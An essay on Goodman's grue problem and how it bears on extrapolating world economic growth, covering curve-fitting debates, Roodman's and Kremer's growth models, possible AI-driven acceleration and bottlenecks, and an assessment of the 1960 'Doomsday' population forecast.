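Every emerald examined so far has been green, and most people infer that emeralds found in the next century will be green too. Goodman defined a rival predicate, *grue*, which applies to a thing if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. If the date is 1 January 2100, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These emeralds therefore seem to support the claim that all emeralds are grue as much as they support the claim that all emeralds are green. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined from that date on will be blue.

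Someone can define a predicate that matches all past observations and yields any prediction. The advice to expect the future to resemble the past is therefore empty until someone specifies in what respect. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if its observed instances support inferences about new cases, and asked why green is projectible and grue is not.

Goodman argued that "grue" seems more complicated than "green" only because we start with "green" and "blue" and need a date to define it. To show this, he invented a second word. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before 2100 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green" as grue and examined before 2100, or bleen and not examined before then. For that person, "All emeralds are green" is the complicated hypothesis, because it means that emeralds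 examined before 2100 are grue and all others are bleen.

Assigning probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Suppose we find one emerald before 2100 and another afterwards, and each is either green or blue. Someone who expects emeralds to be alike might give a probability of 1/3 to green–green, 1/3 to blue–blue, and 1/6 to each mixed pair. After seeing that the first emerald is green, they give the second a 2/3 chance of being green. A speaker of the other language who also expects emeralds to be alike gives 1/3 each to grue–grue and bleen–bleen, which are green–blue and blue–green, and 1/6 to each of the other two pairs. After seeing the same green emerald, they give the second a 1/3 chance of being green.

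### Entrenchment, natural kinds and background theory

Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another term for the same class of things, to make predictions. People have long used "green" this way, but not "grue". When two hypotheses conflict and one uses much better entrenched predicates, Goodman keeps that one. New terms are still admissible because they can inherit entrenchment from related older terms.

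In *No Model, No Inference*, Sober objects that people's use of a word is not evidence about emeralds. A history of use also describes only the past, so it can't favour one claim about the future over another. Some philosophers reply that Goodman meant to describe how people reason, not to justify it, but Sober doubts that the description is accurate. Brian Skyrms, in the chapter after Sober's, defends Goodman's general approach. He thinks that judgments of projectibility should build on earlier judgments and on how the earlier predictions turned out, and that this circularity is harmless. Considering past success as well as past use makes the theory more plausible, but every prediction about emeralds that has come true using "green" would also have come true using "grue".

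In *Natural Kinds* (1969), W. V. Quine proposed that projectible predicates pick out kinds of things that are really alike. People are born with a sense of similarity, by which two green stones are more alike than a green one and a blue one. Quine explained its reliability by natural selection, since animals that group things badly tend to die before they breed. Science then replaces the inborn standard with better ones, which is why zoologists no longer class whales as fish. But selection has worked only on past cases, and ancestors who sorted the world by grue, with its date in 2100, would have survived just as well. Quine accepted that the theory of evolution itself rests on induction and saw nothing wrong with using science to explain why science works, but this doesn't help someone who doubts induction.

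Sober instead uses Bayes's theorem to find out where a preference for green could come from. Suppose "all emeralds are green" has a prior probability of 0.2, "all emeralds are grue" has a prior probability of 0.0001, and the probability that all the examined emeralds would be green was 0.5. Both hypotheses imply what people observed, so the observations double the probability of each, to 0.4 and 0.0002. Green is still 2,000 times as probable as grue, the same ratio as before anyone looked at an emerald.

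Predictions about the next case behave differently from generalizations. Sober illustrates this with an urn filled with 1,000 balls from a source that is half red and half green. Suppose someone takes out 250 balls without putting any back, and all are green. The hypothesis that the whole urn was green is now 2^250 times as probable as before, because a quarter of what it needed has come true. Yet the chance that the next ball is green is still one half. (Sober describes draws with replacement, for which the claim is not quite right. The same ball can come up twice, and 250 green draws would raise the chance of another to about 0.6.)

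A law of growth can gain support in the same way, without its predictions becoming more probable. Each century that fits makes the law more likely to hold for the whole of history, simply because there is less history left in which it could fail. The past supports a prediction about the next century only if some process links the two. With emeralds, the natural assumption is that they share a microstructure that determines their colour. Even with such a link, favourable precedents can raise the probability of a prediction that was very unlikely to begin with and still leave it below one half.

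On this account, people prefer green to grue because of what they already believe about minerals, and calling green "simpler" adds nothing to those beliefs. The main objection is that these beliefs also came from induction. Chemists have examined the microstructure of only some emeralds, all before 2100, and a grue-like hypothesis could be that the rest will have a different one. Sober accepts that every such inference needs a further assumption, and he thinks it is a mistake to ask for beliefs that favour green but are based only on past experience and pure reasoning. That seems right, but it makes the answer only as good as the background theory, and theories about the colour of minerals are far better than theories about the growth of civilizations.

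### Two straight lines

In *Gruesome Simplicity* (1976), the philosopher Graham Priest raised the problem for curve fitting. Someone who has measured two quantities can replace them with others that carry the same information, such as their logarithms. The simplest curve through the new values, when translated back, may differ from the simplest curve through the original values and give a different forecast.

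The two laws of growth are an example of this. ln y rises in a straight line under exponential growth, while y^(−B) falls in a straight line under superexponential growth, at the rate sB, and reaches zero in the explosion year. Someone who plots ln y and someone who plots y^(−B) can each draw a straight line through the points and extend it.

The forecasts are very different. In Roodman's data, GWP was $5.3 trillion in 1950 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, at 1990 prices. The table shows the forecasts from extending a straight line through those two values, with output itself added for comparison.

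| Quantity assumed to follow a straight line | GWP in 2050 |
|---|---|
| y | $104 trillion |
| ln y | $240 trillion |
| y^(−0.55) | Already infinite, in 2040 |

A rule to prefer straight lines therefore can't select a forecast. The observations between the two ends help more, but which line fits them better depends on how far back the lines start. At the midpoint of the period from 1950 to 2019, the line in ln y gives an output of about $20 trillion and the line in y^(−0.55) gives $13 trillion. Recorded output was between $22 and $23 trillion, so the line in ln y is closer. If the lines run from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the midpoint is about 4000 BCE, when recorded output was $2.9 billion. There the line in y^(−0.55) is closer, at $5.6 billion, while the line in ln y gives $343 billion, about 120 times the recorded figure.

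So inside the record, it is partly a matter of fact which quantity follows a straight line. Beyond the record, someone can always define a quantity that behaves like grue. Write Y for output in 2019, the highest level in the data. Let z equal y^(−B) for all levels up to Y, and for higher levels let

z = Y^(−B) × (1 − B × ln(y/Y))

The two parts join smoothly at Y. Since z and y^(−B) are equal for every observation, a straight line in z fits the record as well as a straight line in y^(−B), with the same parameters. The forecasts differ after 2019. If z keeps falling at the rate sB, output grows at the constant rate s·Y^B, about 7% a year with Roodman's values. When y^(−B) reaches zero, output is infinite on the superexponential curve and about six times its 2019 level on the other.

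We can't dismiss z just because its formula changes at Y, since someone used to working with z would find that the formula for y^(−B) changes there. Sensible people might also expect this alternative, unlike blue emeralds. It describes an economy in which size stops adding to the growth rate once output passes a certain level.

### Do parameter counts depend on language?

Forster and Sober had hoped to replace vague judgments of simplicity with a count of adjustable parameters. In 1997 the philosopher Scott DeVito argued, in *A Gruesome Problem for the Curve-Fitting Solution*, that this count depends on language too. The grue hypothesis appears to contain a parameter, the date 2100, while the green hypothesis contains none, so Akaike's criterion would favour green. In the language of grue and bleen, the green hypothesis needs the date instead, so the criterion would favour grue.

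DeVito made a similar argument about curves. A change of coordinates can turn parabolas into straight lines and straight lines into parabolas, so the choice of coordinates seems to determine which of them receives the higher penalty. If so, anyone who uses the criterion must already have chosen one way of describing the world over another, without guidance from the criterion.

Malcolm Forster replied in 1999 that DeVito had miscounted the adjustable parameters. A parameter is adjustable only if changing its value picks out a different member of the family under test. The date 2100 is fixed, so neither hypothesis has any adjustable parameters. Both also fit the observed emeralds equally well, so Akaike's criterion ranks them equal in either language. Leaving the date free does not help, because every date later than the last observation fits equally well. There is then no best estimate and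 no overfitting for a penalty to correct. Forster agreed with DeVito that the criterion does not solve Goodman's riddle, but thought this showed only that its use is limited.

Forster argued that a change of coordinates has to be followed through for the whole family of curves. Suppose we define a new variable w = y − x². The straight line y = 2 + 3x becomes the parabola w = 2 + 3x − x², and the parabola y = 2 + 3x + x² becomes the straight line w = 2 + 3x. But the family of all straight lines in y becomes the family w = a + bx − x², which still has two adjustable parameters, and the family of all parabolas in y becomes the family of all parabolas in w, which still has three. If one family contains another, it still does after any such change. In Akaike's theorem, k measures how much the noise in the data is expected to displace the fitted curve, and renaming the variables does not change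 that displacement.

Forster is right that rewriting a model in different notation does not change its number of parameters. The superexponential law with B free has one more parameter than exponential growth whether the analyst writes it in y, ln y or y^(−B), and its advantage of 31 units of log-likelihood over exponential growth is also the same in each notation.

DeVito's worry still applies in another form, because someone has to decide which families to compare. An analyst who thinks in y will naturally propose y = a + bx, and one who thinks in w will propose w = a + bx, which is a different family with the same number of parameters. The criterion ranks only the families on the list, and it can't separate the straight lines in y^(−B) from those in z, since they fit equally well and have the same number of parameters. Minimum message length has a similar limit. Dowe and colleagues point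 out that its results stay the same if the analyst replaces one parameter with an equivalent one, such as a growth rate with a doubling time. But the results can still change if the analyst chooses different families.

Changing the variable leaves the comparison the same only if the analyst transforms the errors along with the curve. A 10% error in output changes ln y by about 0.1 at any date. In y^(−0.55), the same 10% error is 367 times as large for 10,000 BCE as for 2019. An analyst who fits a line by ordinary least squares in y^(−0.55) is therefore relying mostly on the ancient observations, and is making a different assumption about which observations to trust than one who fits a line the same way in ln y.

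Roodman avoids this by specifying the random process for output and deriving the process for y^(−B) from it. The derivation adds a term that a simple substitution would leave out. Because y^(−B) is a curved function of output, a loss of output raises it by more than an equal gain lowers it, so random shocks slow its average fall, here by about 11%. With the fitted values, y^(−B) would reach zero in about 2044 without shocks, and the extra term delays this to 2047.

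### One family of curves and four series

An analyst has to choose whether to use output at all, as well as how to transform it. Roodman fitted the same random process to GWP, world population, GWP per head, and French GDP per head, which stands in for the richest economies of each period. All four series start in 10,000 BCE and use one value per decade after 1950 where possible.

The explosion year depends on where the simulated histories start. In the third column below, they start from the latest value, as a forecast requires. In the last column, they start in 10,000 BCE, which shows what the fitted model implies about the whole of history.

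| Series | B (standard error) | Median explosion year from the latest value (standard error) | Median explosion year from 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 1527 CE |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) | 1831 CE |
| GWP per head | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 (5) | 6822 BCE |
| French GDP per head | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 (43) | 6674 BCE |

A forecaster who extended population would predict the explosion 128 years later than one who extended output. The two models of income per head are plainly poor. In each, the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE, thousands of years before real incomes grew much. Roodman attributes their high values of B to how suddenly incomes took off a few centuries ago. The French series also gives much weaker evidence for acceleration than GWP does. Allowing for acceleration improves the log-likelihood by about 3 units for the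 French series and 31 for GWP.

The first three dates can't all be right, because GWP is population multiplied by GWP per head. If GWP per head becomes infinite in 2028 while people are still alive, GWP becomes infinite in 2028 too, not in 2047. Exponential growth avoids this problem. If population grows at 1% and GWP per head at 2%, GWP grows at about 3%, so all three grow exponentially. The product of superexponential curves is another superexponential curve only if they share an explosion year.

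Roodman's own theory leads to the same requirement, because in a model where people, capital and technology all contribute to one another's growth, any quantities that explode do so at the same moment. The spread of dates in the table therefore suggests that the one-variable model omits something important.

Roodman prefers to extrapolate GWP for a reason drawn from growth theory. A society reinvests part of its output in the things that make it productive, so output can plausibly drive its own growth. Population is less suitable because its growth also depends on economic conditions, which a model of population alone leaves out. Income per head is less suitable because it isn't itself reinvested. It is a ratio of two quantities that each have their own causes.

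This reason involves no date and would apply equally well if the GWP curve exploded in 2300, so in that sense it is independent of the result. It is less independent of the law, because saying that output feeds its own growth already assumes much of what the superexponential equation expresses, although the data could still have given a B of zero.

Other theories would also favour a different series. Kremer's model, in which more people have more ideas, makes population the natural variable, and von Foerster's group also used population. The two series have separated mainly since 1700. Between 10,000 BCE and 1700, recorded population grew about 150-fold while income per head rose by about two-thirds. Since then, population has grown about 13-fold and income per head about 15-fold. The older record is therefore little help in choosing between the series, although the choice changes the forecast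 by more than a century.

The reason would carry more weight if somebody had stated it and committed to GWP before seeing any of the fits. Roodman's paper presents the reason and the results together, as most papers do, so readers can't tell whether he would still have preferred GWP if population had given the more interesting date.

### What gross world product measures

People observe emeralds directly, but statisticians have to construct GWP by adding up wheat, haircuts, software and everything else, using prices as weights. Relative prices change over time, and different ways of handling the change can produce different laws of growth from the same goods and services.

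Imagine an economy that produces only food, which grows by 1% a year, and computing, which grows by 5%. One statistician values both at the prices of a fixed year. If food makes up most of the total at first, growth climbs from near 1% towards 5%, as in Hanson's sum of exponentials. Another statistician updates the weights every year to match what people spend. If computing gets cheaper at such a pace that it always takes 10% of spending, measured growth is

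0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

in every year. The first series accelerates and the second is exponential, although both describe the same food and the same computers. If the share of spending on computing fell over time, the second series would even slow down. Neither statistician has made a mistake. The fixed-price total shows what each year's goods would have cost in the base year, while the other tracks growth in the things people currently spend their money on.

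The long record combines figures produced by several methods. Growth figures for modern countries come from national accounts, while the figures before 1 CE almost entirely reflect population. The way the series was constructed makes it somewhat like grue, since what it mostly measures changes at a certain date from population to goods. That doesn't make the concept of output meaningless in antiquity, but it weakens the claim that one quantity has followed one law for twelve thousand years.

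New goods are also hard to value, because a product like antibiotics had no price in 1800. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1997 that standard measures greatly underestimate growth because they miss improvements in the quality and variety of goods. De Long's fourfold adjustment for output since 1800 was a rough response to that argument. Spread over two centuries, it adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, nearly as much as the recorded growth rate between 1820 and 1870. Roodman's series leaves the adjustment out, so it omits a kind of growth that may have sped up or slowed down.

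The difficulty is greater for the future. Roodman suggests that if AI systems are doing the economic modelling a century from now, they may count the welfare of artificial minds in GWP, and that such minds could far outnumber people. Versions of GWP with and without artificial minds have the same figures throughout the record, just as "green" and "grue" both apply to every emerald observed so far. One version might explode while the other grew by 3% a year, and past use of the term does not settle which of them a fitted curve is about. Roodman also notes that physical limits on production do not strictly limit GWP, since the value of output depends on what consumers want, though he regards this possibility as academic.

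GWP is still useful for forecasting despite these problems. Over five or ten years most of the same goods remain on sale, so reasonable methods of measurement usually give similar answers. GWP becomes less definite the more the forecast economy differs from today's, and growth to ten times today's output would probably come with many new goods and large changes in relative prices.

Entrenchment gives GWP only modest support because the measure is recent. Governments began to compile national accounts regularly in the 1930s and 1940s, and De Long's 1998 series was the first to estimate world output back a million years. Under Goodman's rule, GWP could inherit some entrenchment from older concepts such as income and harvests. But ln y and y^(−B) are both calculated from GWP, so any entrenchment it inherits supports both equally.

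If the habits of forecasters count, they favour the exponential. Economists have routinely projected output at a percentage growth rate, which extends a straight line in ln y, and hardly anyone has projected y^(−0.55). The habit has served them fairly well, but they formed it during decades when world growth was unusually steady, so its success is weak evidence about periods when the growth rate changes. If anyone had kept output accounts in 1700, the entrenched forecast would have been growth of little more than a tenth of a percent a year, but output grew four times as fast as that over the next 120 years.

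## What knowing the mechanism adds

On Sober's account, people project green and not grue because of what they already believe about minerals. John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that every sound induction rests on facts about its subject matter. Suppose a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C and a few samples of wax melt at 91°C. Chemists accept the inference that all bismuth melts at 271°C but would reject the inference that all wax melts at 91°C, even though the two have the same form. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

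Norton concludes that no universal rule separates good inductions from bad ones. Facts about the subject justify each inference, so "all induction is local." In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton adds that scientists who appeal to simplicity are relying on such facts without stating them. One chapter, *Simplicity in Model Selection*, applies this to Akaike's criterion. Akaike derived the penalty for each parameter from assumptions about how the data arose, chiefly that the family of models being tested contains the true process, without assuming that nature is simple.

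In *The Facts of the Matter*, a reply to Norton, the philosopher Daniel Steel (2005) objects that the main disputes about induction concern its standards and aims, and that facts about the subject being studied can't settle them. The choice between AIC and BIC is partly such a dispute. But whether a growth law will hold in a much larger economy is a question about economies, so Norton's advice to look for the facts that would make the law hold is useful.

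### Carrying a mechanism over to a new case

A *mechanism* is a causal process that produces a pattern and that we understand well enough to say what would stop or change it. Norton mentions the Greek myth of Demeter and Persephone, which correctly predicted a barren season after every fertile one. Someone who relied on the myth in Australia would expect winter in January, a mistake they would avoid if they knew that the Earth's axis is tilted.

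In the 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, Steel described how to use such knowledge. Aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on nuts and grain, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. To judge which animal is the better guide to humans, researchers compare how the liver processes the poison. In all three species, the liver turns aflatoxin into a compound that damages DNA. Mice then neutralize the compound very efficiently, while rats and humans do so much less well, so the rat is the better guide. Researchers need to compare only the steps where the species are likely to differ, so they can use rats to learn about humans before they understand the whole human process.

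The best-known warning about extrapolation in economics is the *Lucas critique*, which Robert Lucas published in 1976. A statistical relation between economic quantities depends on how people behave, which may change when policy changes. In the United States, unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969 while inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%. A government that accepts higher inflation to lower unemployment can break this relation, because once workers expect inflation they ask for higher wages, and the higher inflation no longer lowers unemployment. In 1975, inflation was 9.1% and unemployment 8.5%, partly because of an oil shock. More data from the 1960s would have made the estimate of the old relation more precise, but would not have shown that the relation was about to fail.

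Judging that a mechanism carries over to a new case is also an induction. Researchers have examined only some human livers, and they infer that the rest work the same way. Norton argues that we can control the risk in an induction by investigating the facts behind it. Relying on a mechanism therefore has an advantage over extending a curve when we can check those facts separately. The history of the world economy is a single case, but researchers can study how income affects birth rates in hundreds of populations. The advantage is smaller when part of the mechanism has never operated before, because researchers have no cases of that part to study.

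### More people, more ideas

The mechanism that most writers propose for accelerating growth is a loop. More people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and output feeds more people. Kremer turned this into equations. Let A be the level of technology, P the population and y total output, produced on a fixed amount of land:

y = A·P^(1−f)

The exponent f is land's share, which measures how much crowding reduces the value of extra workers. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate for farming economies. At that value, doubling the population without better technology raises output by only 59%.

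Kremer next assumes, with Malthus, that population grows until income per person falls back to some fixed level m. Output is then m·P, and putting this into the first equation gives

A = m·P^f

If f is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Finally, each person is equally likely to invent something, and everyone can use each invention. The growth rate of technology is therefore g·P, where g measures how inventive people are.

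Since A is proportional to P^f, the growth rate of technology is f times that of population. Population therefore grows at the rate (g/f)·P. Output is proportional to population, so it grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

dy/dt = s·y², where s = g/(f·m)

This is the superexponential law with B = 1. Kremer also considers a more general rule from the economist Charles Jones, in which ideas may become harder to find as technology advances. If the growth rate of technology is g·P·A^(−β), the same steps give

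dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), where B = 1 − f·β

If β is 1, each inventor adds the same absolute amount to technology instead of the same percentage, and B is two-thirds when f is one-third. With the same f, Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B would correspond to a β of about 1.35.

The derivation gives a reason, apart from the fit, to consider the superexponential family. That reason isn't wholly independent of the data, since von Foerster's group had published the pattern decades before Kremer explained it. The derivation also shows that B depends on β and on land's share, f, which exposes a weakness, because some estimates of these values imply no acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 for the American economy from 1930 to 2015. With that β and f at one-third, B would be about −0.03, and growth would not accelerate.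 If f is only 0.1, which Kremer also considers for an economy with capital, B is 0.69.

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* raises the same problem, noting that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when a key parameter is estimated from recent data. Nobody knows whether an estimate from modern research applies to innovation in early farming societies. Garfinkel also suspected, after limited reading on the history of agriculture, that the model overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times.

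### Regions that lost contact with one another

Kremer tested the effect of population size on invention without relying on the dubious record of ancient growth rates. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and cut the land routes between several inhabited regions. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been more advanced when Europeans restored contact around 1500.

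The larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World had the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. Tasmanians had neither boomerangs nor polished stone tools, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to size, the chance of the four surviving regions falling in exactly this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

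Kremer also calculated how densely populated each region should have been, after setting the strength of the effect to match the Old World:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Set to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

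The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. Kremer gets a closer figure, about 0.2, by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. The calculation also requires population to affect growth about six times as strongly as in Kremer's regression on world data, though part of that gap comes from differences between the two methods.

The odds of 1 in 24 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are calculated by assuming that the order is random. A large continent differs from a small island in many ways besides its number of inventors. For example, it has more plants and animals to domesticate and more kinds of climate, and either could produce the same order. Four or five cases are too few to separate these causes. The test supports the claim that isolation and small numbers hold technology back, but it gives little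 help in estimating B.

### When richer people had fewer children

In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts immediately to better technology. A fuller version accounts for the limit on how fast real populations can grow. As technology improves faster, population has to grow faster to keep income per person at its old level. Population grows faster only if people are slightly better off, so income rises slowly. Eventually technology improves too fast for population to keep up, and income rises quickly. At high incomes people have fewer children, partly because they lose more income by taking time away from work and partly because they spend more on educating each child, so population growth falls.

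This change is called the *demographic transition*. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), a self-described speculative essay, argues that extra output used to become food, which supported more people and therefore more inventors. Now it mostly becomes higher incomes and more machines, and because "tractors can't invent things," growth has stopped accelerating.

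A curve whose only variable is GWP can't represent this change, because it doesn't include population separately. Under Roodman's fit, the slow growth since 1970 can only be bad luck. Kremer observed that population growth had fallen below its old trend because of higher incomes, rather than the wars or epidemics of earlier centuries. Incomes have stayed high since then, so the mechanism supports the view that growth stopped depending on output in the old way, and gives no reason to expect it to return to the trend on its own.

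The mechanism also explains why growth might be steady afterwards. If the number of inventors grows at a constant rate n, technology settles at a growth rate of n/β, where extra inventors just make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Kremer found values that fit both periods with the same rule for ideas, using a version in which research can also rise more than in proportion to population. They give B = 1 under Malthusian conditions and 2% technological growth today from 1% population growth. Kremer chose the values to match those facts, so the match doesn't test the model. But no curve with a fixed B above zero could produce both patterns.

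Roodman doubts that population explains the steadiness. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per head kept growing at much the same pace. One answer is that Americans also use ideas from other countries. Another is that a growing share of people went into research. Research effort rose by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, and dividing by Bloom's β of 3.1 gives technological growth of 1.4% a year. The share of people in research can't rise forever, so if this explanation is right, growth should eventually slow as population levels off.

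### How AI could restore the loop

If AI systems can do research and companies can copy them, output can buy inventors again. Money pays for computers, the computers run more AI researchers, and their ideas raise output. Slate Star Codex suggests that this could put growth back on its hyperbolic path, at least until something else gets in the way. Three conditions must hold:

1. AI systems must be able to replace human researchers, and not only help them. If one AI doubles a scientist's speed, a second one won't necessarily triple it.
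2. Ideas must not become harder to find so quickly that the additional researchers make no difference to the growth rate.
3. No other necessary input, such as computing power, experiments or human decisions, may stay scarce enough to hold everything back.

Roodman's theoretical model helps with the condition on ideas. In his illustration, output depends on technology, equipment, people, education and natural resources, with exponents of 0.3 each for equipment, people and education, and 0.1 for resources. If output feeds every input except resources, steady growth is essentially impossible, and growth either dies away or keeps speeding up. Economists get steady growth from models of this type only by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

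Roodman shows that Bloom's finding of falling research productivity can be consistent with this. He treats research as something that output buys directly, which changes the estimate of β from 3.1 to 4.0. As in Kremer's model, growth speeds up with size if f·β is below 1, but f is now the combined exponent of all the inputs that output can't increase. If resources are the only such input, f·β is 0.1 × 4.0 = 0.4, so growth accelerates even though ideas are becoming much harder to find.

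If population no longer responds to output, though, f rises to 0.4 and f·β to 1.6. Growth then settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth. Roodman is right that steady growth needs an input from outside the loop, but population has been such an input since the demographic transition.

AI that could do everything people do would bring f back down to about 0.1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that once AI matches the total human research effort, the effective number of researchers grows fivefold every year for a decade. Even with β at 3.1, technology reaches about 50 times its starting level by the end of the decade, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. Falling returns mean that each advance takes more research, but a large enough increase in researchers can outweigh them. The projection depends on the assumption that nothing else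 limits those researchers.

### Weak links

Kremer and Roodman both make the strong assumption that an input's exponent stays the same however scarce the input becomes. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is roughly the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that producers use when their relative price changes by 1%. Fixed exponents correspond to σ = 1.

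The central question in Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) is whether σ is above or below 1. Suppose computers improve quickly while the supply of labour barely grows. If σ is above 1, producers need less and less labour, and growth can increase without limit. In a simulation with σ at 1.25, a fixed workforce and computing capital that improved by 10% a year, growth passed 200% a year after about 70 years. If σ is below 1, labour's share of costs rises towards 100%, and cheap computing eventually makes almost no difference. In terms of Roodman's model, f would climb towards 1 however small it was at the start.

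The same question arises within research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research that is possible when AI can do a share α of the tasks and computing power is unlimited. With L human researchers, the ceiling is

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table shows how many times the output of humans alone this allows:

| Share of tasks AI can do | No substitution (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.5) |
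|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

People remain a bottleneck until AI can do everything, but the ceiling they put on research becomes very high well before then. The paper distinguishes two kinds of progress that have to continue together. *Capability* lets AI do more of the tasks, which raises the ceiling. *Efficiency* lets the same computers run more AI researchers, which works like population growth and moves research closer to the ceiling. If capability doesn't keep pace with efficiency, growth eventually slows because people limit it.

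Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to estimate how strongly such "weak links" hold back the whole economy. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the gain from automation came from moving more tasks to machines. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their *total factor productivity* (output relative to all measured inputs) would have grown 87% less by 2023.

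Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. The results are preliminary and rest partly on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. Still, the two simulations differ because of an assumption about automation that people can check as it happens, unlike the choice between ln y and y^(−0.55).

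Economists disagree about how much bottlenecks matter. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. For example, someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test, however fast the computer runs the test. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues have a model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. These views are compatible in principle and differ mainly over how quickly automation will reach the tasks that are hardest to automate.

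Computing power may be another weak link, because AI researchers need it for experiments as well as for thinking. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how well researchers' work can replace computing power at leading AI companies. When the model took into account that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, σ came out near zero, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra computers. The result depended heavily on how the model described research, and the data were limited. It also concerns an explosion driven by better software alone, whereas in the full loop output can buy more computers too.

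### Signs of acceleration so far

Nordhaus proposed six signs that should appear in economic data if a singularity were approaching, which he defined as growth above 20% a year. He looked for them in American data ending around 2014:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (σ above 1) | Ambiguous, with σ close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
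| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it would not reach 80% until about 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, but the singularity would be over a century away |
| Unmeasured gains are raising productivity in other industries | No |

Capital's share matters because, in Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20% a year when that share reached about 80%. The tests were a sensible check on claims that computers were already transforming growth, but the data predate today's AI systems. The dates in the table also come from extending straight lines, so they have the same problems as other extrapolations.

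World output has not visibly accelerated since, and forecast growth for 2026 is close to the average since 1900. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates of what AI will add to productivity growth over roughly the next decade. Daron Acemoglu expects less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculate about 0.7. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that Jones also expects modest effects in the medium term, even though he accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly.

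Slow growth now is weak evidence against a later explosion. If weak links hold the economy back until machines can do nearly everything, growth will look ordinary for much of the time AI is improving. Evidence about research itself is more direct. AI already does some research, and Jones and Tonetti give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared 912 economics papers written by AI with papers by human economists. Only 7 of the AI papers beat the median human paper on both the quality of the idea and its execution, and ideas accounted for about 71% of the gap between AI and human papers. The result covers only economics and the systems available by early 2026, and newer systems are stronger. Repeating the comparison with each generation of AI would show whether the gap in ideas is closing. To find out whether output can buy inventors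 again, researchers would also need to measure how much more research an organization gets when it doubles its spending on AI without hiring anyone.

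## How forecasts from fitted curves have turned out

It may take years to find out whether AI can restore the loop between output and ideas, but some forecasts from fitted curves are already old enough to check. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted the superexponential law to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. When that day passed, the world population was about 8.3 billion.

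### The 1960 population forecast

Their formula for the number of people at date t, in years, was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

The curve missed the 24 estimates by about 7% on average, and its explosion year had a stated error of 5.5 years. The table compares the curve's values with the United Nations' 2024 estimates, both for mid-year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
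|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

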